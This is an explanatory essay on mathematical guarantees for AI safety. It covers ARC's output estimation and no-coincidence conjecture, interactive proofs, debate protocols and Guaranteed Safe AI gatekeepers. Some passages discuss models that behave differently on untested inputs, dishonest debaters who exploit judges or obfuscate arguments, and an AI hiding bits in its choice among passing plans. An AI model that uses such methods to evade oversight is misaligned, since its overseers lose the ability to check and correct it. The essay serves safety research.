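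New arguments can also make an estimate worse. The first correction for x and x + 2 is valid, but it moved the estimate from 1.75 below the true number to 4.5 above it. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any method of heuristic estimation, however good. They wanted a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Its guesses should be consistent with one another, agree with any proof among the arguments, and not depend on irrelevant arguments or the order in which arguments arrive. They knew of no program that met all these conditions.

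### Estimating a network's output from its weights

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more concrete target. Its *Competing with sampling* starts from a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers want to know how often catastrophes occur, but if the rate is 1 in 10¹⁸, random testing will almost certainly never produce one. The program might label an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives the catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸.

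The goal is to have an estimator for each type of network that computes the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimator may use an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the network and need not make sense to people. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will far outperform sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

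The estimator must not assume that the network behaves the same way on unexamined inputs as on examined ones. Suppose a network reads n bits, a simple heuristic argument predicts an output of 0, and the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. A statistician would estimate the average output over all inputs as near 1, but the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimator should give 100/2ⁿ until it receives a reason why the other inputs should also give 1. This rule would be an unreasonable way to predict ordinary networks, but it is meant for models that behave well on the inputs people test and differently on others. ARC calls such estimators "mechanistic", although its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says the group has no clear definition of the word.

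A single ReLU unit shows how an estimate can do without samples. If its input z follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives the average output exactly:

average of ReLU(z) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

Sampling would take about 3,400 random inputs to reach a typical error of 0.01. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again close to normal. The estimator computes the mean and variance of that input from the weights and from the means, variances and correlations in the layer before, and repeats this step until it reaches the output. Because the inputs to later layers are only approximately normal, it can also track cumulants, statistics that measure how far groups of three, four or more units depart from a normal distribution. Tracking them improves the estimate but takes much more computation, since a layer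 of 256 units contains about 175 million groups of four.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer and random weights. For reference values, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, sampling needed around 1,000 times as much computation to match the estimator's accuracy. With four, it needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the estimator was less efficient than sampling once it tracked groups of four. They also proved that, for networks of fixed depth whose units compute polynomials, the estimator's advantage over sampling at high accuracy grows in proportion to the width.

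The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks so that the average output equalled the probability that a value exceeds 3. The estimator used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss, its typical error was under 30 per cent.

These results are for networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. The guarantees no longer hold once training begins, because it creates relationships among the weights that the estimator does not account for. In one small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In an earlier project, the Alignment Research Center estimated how often small trained transformers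 produce a particular rare token. Extrapolating from the models' internal values was more accurate than plain sampling, but less accurate than searching for inputs likely to produce the token.

ARC plans to explain trained networks by watching the training and recording each new structure as it forms. The finished weights alone may not be enough, because cryptographers believe that anyone with access to a program can scramble it so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it computes. Little of this plan exists yet. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Little work has gone into handling real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, instead of random numbers, or into defining what counts as a good output. The second problem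 is the specification gap, which a better estimator does not narrow.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan also assumes that a network's surprising behaviour has an explanation to be found. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, turned this assumption into a mathematical question, which Aaronson states for neural networks. Let C be a network that reads 2n bits and returns n numbers, and let an output in which all n numbers are negative stand for a catastrophe. The task is to distinguish two cases:

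- NO: the weights of C are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.
- YES: for every one of the 2²ⁿ inputs, at least one of the n outputs is positive.

If a random network behaves like a random function, it is very unlikely to have the YES property by chance. With n = 10 there are about a million inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making all ten outputs negative. The probability that no input does is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

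One input is enough to demonstrate a catastrophe, as with software exploits. The conjecture is that the absence of catastrophes also has a short certificate. Under this conjecture, a fast verifier exists that accepts some short certificate for every network without catastrophes, but accepts no certificate for 99 per cent of random networks.

A simple certificate is possible when the last layer's weights for the second output are the exact negatives of those for the first. One output is then positive and the other negative, unless both are zero. The certificate only has to identify these two rows of weights, which the verifier can compare without running the network.

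Christiano's reason for believing the conjecture resembles a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies this to circuits of simple logic gates, for which Christiano first asked the question. A property with a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ should not occur by luck, so a circuit that has it must contain special structure, and anyone who knows that structure should be able to describe it briefly. Eric Neyman of ARC reports some evidence from experiments with small circuits that had the property, where the reason was obvious each time from looking at the circuit. However, structure is easier to see in a small circuit than in a large one.

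Aaronson is sceptical because he suspects that a network with the YES property would usually have it for a reason too complicated for any short certificate to express. The conjecture is also close to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. ARC's version would be equivalent to NP = coNP if the verifier had to reject all random circuits without the property, instead of 99 per cent of random circuits. NP = coNP implies that whenever a puzzle like the delivery driver's has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The 1 per cent allowance makes the conjecture much weaker, but it also means that the verifier is not sound, because it may accept a network that has suspicious structure but still produces a catastrophe on some input.

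ARC says a refutation might lead it to change direction and abandon its belief that networks are explainable. A proof would be of limited help, since a certificate can exist without anyone being able to find it.

The question makes sense only if random networks really behave like random functions, and many do not. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, found the condition. It concerns the activation function σ, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, such as ReLU. In a very wide network, two unrelated inputs have the following correlation after one application of σ:

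(average of σ(z))² / (average of σ(z)²), where z follows the standard normal distribution.

For ReLU this is 0.40²/0.5, or about 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after the second layer and 0.60 after the third, and approaches 1 as more layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for every input. At least one of its n outputs is nearly always positive, so almost every random network has the YES property and there is no coincidence to explain.

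If the average of σ(z) is zero, the correlation starts at zero for unrelated inputs and shrinks towards zero for others. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that outputs become nearly independent if and only if σ is nonlinear and has this zero average. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, and so does ReLU after subtracting 1/√(2π) from its output. They ignore some small effects of finite width, and their argument may hold only for networks whose width grows exponentially with their depth.

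Their paper's version of the conjecture needs a small correction. It uses n input bits, so a random network has, on average, exactly one input that makes all outputs negative. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks would have no such input, which is too common to count as an outrageous coincidence. Aaronson's version avoids this problem by using 2n bits. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

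### What a revisable guarantee would give up

A valid proof about a program stays valid whatever anyone later discovers, but new information can overturn a heuristic estimate and show that it was very far off. In ARC's example of the three conditions, the estimated probability of a catastrophe was 10⁻¹⁸. If a common cause makes all three conditions occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The original calculation would not reveal this error. A sound upper bound on the probability can also be far off, but only by overstating the risk.

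Optimisation makes such errors more likely. ARC wants developers to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably low. That training equally favours safe models and models whose dangers the estimator misses. The estimator would have to stay accurate on networks selected for having low estimates, which is much harder than being accurate on random ones.

Outsiders would also lose the ability to check the evidence themselves. A proof assistant can check a proof from an untrusted source, and methods in which a weak verifier checks a strong prover are designed to do something similar. ARC's estimator, by contrast, may rely on explanations that it cannot verify. ARC argues that this is acceptable when the same trusted procedure produces both the network and its explanation. Its example is a training process that tries many candidates and keeps one with an unusually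 high average output. Someone who watched the process knows that the average is high, but may have no short proof of it from the weights. A government inspector who receives only the finished network and its explanation would have to trust the developer.

For many purposes these losses would be tolerable. Engineers already revise their estimates of how often aircraft parts fail, and an estimate that detects a one-in-a-million danger before it occurs would be much better than tests that never encounter it. But a regulator who approved a model on this basis would need to know which arguments the estimate included and be able to withdraw the approval if a new argument changed the number. Withdrawal is possible for a model running on a company's own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

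## Weak verifiers that check strong provers

An inspector who cannot repeat a developer's work can still cross-examine the developer. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave this idea a mathematical form, the interactive proof. The verifier has limited time and can toss coins, while the prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. Kolli and Anand (2026), in *Verification in ML*, state two conditions:

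- *Completeness:* if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a very small probability.

Suppose a prover claims that two railway maps without station names show different networks, meaning that no matching of their stations makes them the same. Kolli and Anand note that a written proof would have to rule out all n! matchings of n stations, which is more than two billion billion for 20 stations. A conversation can be much shorter. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the maps, redraws it with the stations in random places, and asks the prover which map it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, nothing in the redrawn map depends on the coin, so even the most powerful prover is right only half the time. If the verifier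 repeats the test 20 times, a prover making a false claim has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly every time.

### What IP = PSPACE means

IP is the class of questions for which a true "yes" has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved around 1990 that IP equals PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes the question of whether the delivery driver has no route within the limit. Every true claim of this kind therefore has an interactive proof, even if some have no short written proof.

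The method turns logic into arithmetic. For the puzzle "A or B", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula g(A, B) = A + B − AB equals 1 when the puzzle is satisfied and 0 when it is not. The prover claims that the puzzle has three solutions, so g should add up to 3 over the four combinations of 0 and 1.

1. The prover adds g(A, 0) and g(A, 1) and sends the result, s(A) = A + 1. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3.
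2. The verifier picks a random number for A, say 5. Since s(5) = 6, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends t(B) = g(5, B) = 5 − 4B. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 6.
4. The verifier picks a random number for B, say 7, and computes t(7) and g(5, 7). Both are −23, so she accepts.

A prover who claims four solutions must send a false line in step 1, because the true one adds up to 3. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so if the verifier picks one of a million numbers at random, the chance that the false line gives the true value there is at most one in a million. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and in the last step the verifier computes the true value herself. A puzzle with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations but takes only n rounds. To prove that a puzzle has no solution, the prover shows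 that the sum is 0.

The last step works only because the verifier has the formula g. IP = PSPACE applies only to claims already stated mathematically. The theorem also sets no limit on the prover's work, so researchers later looked for "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which an honest prover needs only a realistic amount of computation and the verifier needs far less.

### Models that prove their own answers

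Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a neural network to be the prover. They start from a task with exactly one correct answer to each question, a verifier V that someone has proved sound for that task, and a distribution μ of questions. A model is β-self-proving if

*for a question drawn from μ, the model gives an answer and convinces V that it is correct with probability at least β.*

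This success rate is an average, whereas the soundness of V holds for every question and every prover, including a model that has read V's code. If questions in use differ from those in training, a self-proving model may prove fewer of its answers. This distribution shift makes the model less useful, but accepted answers remain as reliable because V still rejects wrong ones.

They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 12 and 18, the model might answer 6 and supply the multipliers −1 and 1 as its proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides their difference, which is 6, so no common divisor is larger. A wrong answer always fails. An answer of 9 fails because 9 doesn't divide 12. An answer of 3 fails, although 3 divides both numbers, because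 every sum of whole-number multiples of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6, so no valid multipliers give 3.

Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In one method, Transcript Learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted, which here means answers with correct multipliers. In a variant, the model also learns to write out some intermediate steps of the calculation, which a simple program removes before the verifier sees the proof. In the other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model generates its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. RLVF needs no example proofs, but the model must already produce accepted proofs some of the time.

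| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not trained to prove |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The RLVF run took more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. Models trained with intermediate steps also proved answers that needed more steps than their training examples included, so they did more than copy the procedure.

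The model in the top row would rank first on a benchmark, but about 2 in every 1,000 of its answers are wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Out of 1,000 answers from the model in the bottom row, about 960 come with a proof, 26 are correct without one and 14 are wrong. The user can rely on all 960 answers that have a proof, though she has to give up the 26 correct ones that don't. That is usually a good exchange when the answer is for a drug dose or a bridge.

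The drawback is that someone has to write a verifier for each task and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each ability. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as a version of their RLVF. However, many of the checkers used in such training only compare the model's answer with a stored solution, so they can't help a user check answers to new problems. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the verifier as well, which could extend the method to tasks for which nobody can write one. But a trained verifier comes without a proof that it rejects every wrong answer, so someone would again have to prove something about a neural network.

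### Checking a model that someone else trained

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who claims to have collected good data and trained a good model. The seller offers the buyer a trial, in which the model is 80 per cent accurate. The buyer can confirm this figure with a few thousand labelled examples of her own, but she still doesn't know whether it is a good result, because another model of the same kind might have reached 95 per cent.

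In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) studied how much data a buyer needs to check that a model is close to the best in an agreed class, in the PAC sense, if she can question a seller she does not trust. For one class, a single message from the seller lets her check the model with far fewer examples than she would need to train one. For functions that combine a small number of parities (a parity is whether an odd number of selected bits are 1), the buyer can use data that is easier to obtain. She needs only random examples, while the seller requests labels for inputs it chooses. For another class, however, checking a model takes almost as many examples as training one.

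These classes are much simpler than the set of functions a large language model can compute, and nobody has shown that a buyer of such a model would save anything. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy on one distribution. (Cryptographic proofs that a provider ran a stated model are another matter, since a provider can faithfully run a bad model.)

### Proof-carrying output

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) return to checking each answer and add a record of who relied on what. A public authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate for any input x and output y. The AI system supplies its output with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning the output complies, and an independent program checks the proof. Before acting on the output, the user enters a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment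 fixes the question, rule, output, proof, version of the checking program and time, without revealing the proof.

If a dispute arises, an auditor can open the commitment, and the user cannot substitute a better proof or deny having relied on the output. Avni and colleagues built working examples for computing taxes, checking that an autonomous vehicle follows its rules, and making recommendations transparent. They also suggest that authorities publish small language models trained to write proofs for their own rules.

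They exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule. If a taxpayer enters forged receipts, the ledger would later help establish who was responsible, which matters in law but does not prevent the harm.

### Debate about claims that people judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge claims that no program can check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a much less capable person decides which is right. The hope is that the systems will find it harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

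Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the example of a long contract written by a language model. Whether each passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, but asking experts to read every contract would cost too much. They model the task as a set of instructions in ordinary language that can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions and here stands for a person's judgement.

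IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general when a computation consults such a black box. The "A or B" example suggests why. The verifier could evaluate g at A = 5 and B = 7 because g was a formula. A lawyer can judge a contract with or without a clause, but not one in which the clause has the value 5.

Debate uses a second prover in place of the missing algebra. One debater sets out every step of the argument that the contract is acceptable. The other is rewarded for exposing errors and points to a step that fails. The judge considers only the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, with suitable protocols, the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation. The result also covers judges whose answers vary at random, and the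 researchers used Lean to check the main theorem for that case.

The theorems assume that one debater argues honestly, that both can predict how people would answer, and that the honest one can write out a complete argument in which a person could judge every step. For a large change to a program, such an argument would require documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

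In a recursive debate, the debaters don't have to write out the whole argument. One debater splits the claim into parts, the other challenges one part, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes reported that debaters in experiments could defeat this method by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

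*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Let x be a 600-digit product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater has a one in ten chance of challenging the false claim, and then faces the same choice among ten narrower ranges.

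In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits the claim, and the opposing estimator only gives probabilities. Here the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a probability of 90 per cent, but the probability that all ten are true is 0. The prover must then pick a claim and bet that its probability is too high or too low. Since the prover does not know where the factor is either, such bets earn nothing on average. If the prover could find the factor, the estimator could too, because the theorem lets the estimator consult copies of the prover.

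The protocol's theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim:

- *An honest prover can win.* If the prover can answer every subclaim and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- *A dishonest prover cannot win as much.* For every prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator does more work.

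An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most do. Overturning the majority requires flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has ρ = 100.

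The limit on the dishonest prover does not depend on stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting sound but delicate arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for imprecise human judgements, but it seriously restricts the protocol's use in engineering and law, where one wrong step can make a conclusion false.

The numbers are also less favourable than "not much more computation" suggests. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096. Another theorem covers training that has reached an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. In this example, it guarantees more than 95 per cent correct answers only if the prover lacks answers to subclaims on at most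 about one question in 410,000, and if arguments are unstable no more often than that. These are worst-case guarantees, and training may do much better, but their conditions are too demanding to certify a real system.

The main theorem also needed repair, because an early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the theorem false. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors for the July 2026 version. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust theorems through this kind of checking by other people.

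Experiments have mostly concerned simpler debates. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. However, the debaters' advantage over the judges was that they could read the story, not that they could reason better. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues used games between language models to estimate how well weak models could oversee much stronger ones. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and less than 14 per cent in three other games. Debate did better than the other games, but oversight that fails almost half the time is far from a proof.

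### Spot checks with a single prover

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They study what a single prover can achieve when a computation relies on human judgements. No method works for every such computation, because when the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

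One solution is to assume that the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the answers does not change the result. The verifier can then check a random selection. If ε is 1 per cent, for example, a prover who falsifies more than that fraction has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping 500 random checks, and falsifying fewer answers would not change the result. The full protocols also check that the prover asked the right questions. The most efficient one requires a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε and is sound only against provers with realistic computing power.

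Chen and colleagues also mention contracts, but a contract can badly violate this assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but not against a prover who concentrates on one clause. If k people judge each of n clauses and one bad clause spoils the contract, a prover only has to falsify about k/2 of the nk answers, or 1/(2n) of them, whatever k is. The verifier therefore needs at least as many judgements as there are clauses.

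The other solution is to assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, like g in the "A or B" example. One query is then enough. The method may help to check answers drawn from a large collection of documents, because anyone can convert a database into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do the same for a lawyer's judgement.

### Can human judgement replace a specification?

When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team hoped that results such as IP = PSPACE would show how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful AI system to tell the truth. Aaronson doubts that anyone can formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", which is a direct objection to this approach because the verifier in these theorems needs a mathematical statement to check.

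The debate theorems contain a partial reply, although the earliest predate his talk. Nobody has to define "fair" to debate whether a contract is fair. The procedure for breaking the question into smaller ones is formal, but people apply words like "fair" to a single clause in their ordinary sense. This can narrow the specification gap where people judge the small questions well and the small answers settle the large one.

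The debate theorems assume that a human judge's answer depends only on the question, apart from random variation that is independent each time. Real people also respond to wording and flattery, which a debater can choose. Asking more people averages out independent errors but doesn't correct a misconception that most of them share. Training two debaters to win makes judging errors more likely if the easiest way to win is to exploit such weaknesses.

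People also judge debates only during training. After deployment, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the models debate without human judges, and the user trusts an answer unless the opposing model points out a flaw. Distribution shift is a problem here too, because the opponent may fail to point out flaws when the questions are unfamiliar.

Aaronson's sentence, "This AI will do what I want", also covers every future action, whereas a single debate concerns one answer or one plan. Developers could require a debate before each important action, but the judge would then have to decide what the action would cause. A lawyer can tell whether a clause is unfair by reading it, but a biologist cannot tell from the plan for a new organism whether it will spread outside the laboratory. If neither debater knows, they cannot find the answer by dividing up the question.

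## Guaranteed Safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

To judge a plan by its consequences, people need a description of how the world will respond to it. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals that make such a description part of the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined the family in a position paper with 17 authors, including Russell, Szegedy, Tegmark and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. A system of this kind comes with a guarantee that rests on three parts:

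- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

The guarantee can be a proof that no violation ever occurs, or a sound upper bound on the probability of one. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker form, an estimate that is certain to approach a correct bound as the computation runs longer. The ACAS Xu proofs covered only the networks' advice, but with a world model, a proof could also cover whether the aircraft collide.

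A gatekeeper is a program that applies these parts to an untrusted AI system. The AI system proposes a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and allows the plan only if the proof is valid. As with Szegedy's verified superintelligence, people don't have to understand the AI system or know its motives, but they do have to trust the world model.

A plan that meets the specification could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 different plans would all pass, the AI system can encode ten bits of information in its choice among them. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI system can only give the one correct answer or decline to answer. But most practical tasks have many good solutions. A school could make the solution unique by asking for the first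 valid timetable in some fixed order, but proving that no earlier timetable is valid can be much harder than proving that this one is.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
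| Specification (0–7) | 1: the general impressions of human judges | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

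A high level for one part does not make up for a low level for another. A flawless proof about a trained simulator guarantees only that the simulator will predict no harm. The paper's eight example applications become less precise as they become more ambitious. The specification for translating a program from one language to another is that both versions behave alike. The specification for a medical agent is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is "a model of the human body". Engineers can come close to writing down the first specification today, but the second mostly restates what patients want.

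### A temperature that must not exceed 30 degrees

Suppose an AI system controls the temperature T of a greenhouse. In each step it chooses a control u, which heats the greenhouse if positive and cools it if negative. Sunshine, wind and open doors add a disturbance d. The world model is

next T = T + u + d, where d is at most 1.

The specification is that T never exceeds 30. The AI system proposes this rule:

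u = 2 if T ≤ 27, and u = −1 otherwise.

The proof uses the invariant T ≤ 30, which must be true at the start. There are two cases:

- If T is at most 27, the next temperature is at most 27 + 2 + 1 = 30.
- If T is above 27 but at most 30, the next temperature is at most 30 − 1 + 1 = 30.

No step can break the invariant, so by induction the limit holds forever. If the rule heated the greenhouse at temperatures up to 28, the proof would fail, because the next temperature could be 28 + 2 + 1 = 31.

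Suppose a hot afternoon brings a disturbance of 1.5 per step. From 27 degrees, the temperature rises to 27 + 2 + 1.5 = 30.5. Under the rule, the greenhouse then cools by 1 per step while the sun adds 1.5, so the temperature rises by half a degree per step and reaches 40.5 after another 20 steps. The proof is still valid for every greenhouse in which d never exceeds 1, but the world model wrongly assumed that this greenhouse was one of them, which is another example of the modelling gap.

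The owner could correct the model to allow disturbances of up to 1.5 degrees. If the equipment can cool by only 1 degree per step, no rule can then meet the specification, and a sound verifier will reject them all. If it can cool by 1.5 degrees, a rule that heats only at or below 26.5 degrees works, since 26.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 30. In this example, a more cautious world model therefore requires stronger cooling equipment and a lower greenhouse temperature.

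Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a runtime monitor, which checks whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and a backup system that takes over if it doesn't. The monitor can calculate d after every step from the control and the temperatures before and after the step. Under the original rule, though, it would detect the disturbance of 1.5 only when the greenhouse was already at 30.5 degrees. The owner can add a margin with a rule that heats only when T is at most 26, which keeps T at or below 29 as long as d is at most 1. If d then rises to as much as 2, the first bad step ends at 30 or below, and a backup that cools by 2 can keep T at or below 30. This argument still depends on an assumption about the weather, but assuming that d never exceeds 2 is safer than assuming that it never exceeds 1.

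The backup can also make the proof much easier. In the design that Ammann calls a black-box simplex architecture, the gatekeeper only has to check that the backup could still keep the system safe after the AI system's next move. In the original greenhouse, cooling by 1 can hold any temperature up to 30. The gatekeeper can allow any control u for which T + u + 1 is at most 30, and cool by 1 otherwise. The AI system can be a neural network of any size, because the proof no longer depends on how it chooses controls.

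If people can estimate how often the world model fails, they can include that in the guarantee. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per minute and ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 99 per cent for ten minutes but only 24 per cent for a day. This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before the time runs out. Time-limited approval works better for running a greenhouse than for carrying out a plan whose effects last for decades.

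### Proof as the only path

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that checking a proof is easy. One checker that can handle all of ordinary mathematics has only 300 lines of code.

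They want machines to require a proof of safety wherever an AI system could cause harm. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the synthesis machine and the drones would not operate without such a proof. Computer chips would run only proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Global industry standards would require such chips wherever computing power is great enough to be dangerous.

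Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system is built, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration of the alternative. An automated method extracted the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add and wrote it in Python, which led to a proof in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. He also proposed outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling a drug without them.

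Tegmark and Omohundro mean "only" in a weaker sense than it suggests. They accept that a world with AGI might be safe without proofs, but say that people could not be highly confident of this in advance. They also claim that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a vulnerability. This does not follow, because a program can be safe even if no proof of its safety exists. As a design rule, however, the claim matches Kang and Kim's advice to build systems so that a proof exists.

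The claim that no AI system can do what is provably impossible holds only within the model used in the proof. The Meltdown flaw showed this for proofs that assumed the processor was secure. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware, which requires a model of its physics.

### Can people model the surroundings well enough?

Sanjit Seshia, who also co-wrote the position paper, had described this difficulty in 2022 with two colleagues. The designers of a self-driving car may not know how many people and vehicles it will meet, let alone what those people intend to do. Seshia and his colleagues treated this as a research problem. They proposed to write down the assumptions that a proof depends on, learn parts of the model from data, and monitor whether the assumptions hold while the car is driving.

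Seshia also proposed writing the specification for the whole system instead of each component. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a world model can represent a pedestrian as a body with a position, and the specification can require the car never to touch one. But the proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera software overlooks someone, and that assumption has to come from tests.

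People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the specification holds for every member of the set. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses treat uncertainty in a similar way. The method is sound if the set is large enough, but a large set can make the system useless. If the model allows every pedestrian on the pavement to step out at any moment, a car that must never hit anyone can only drive very slowly through a city.

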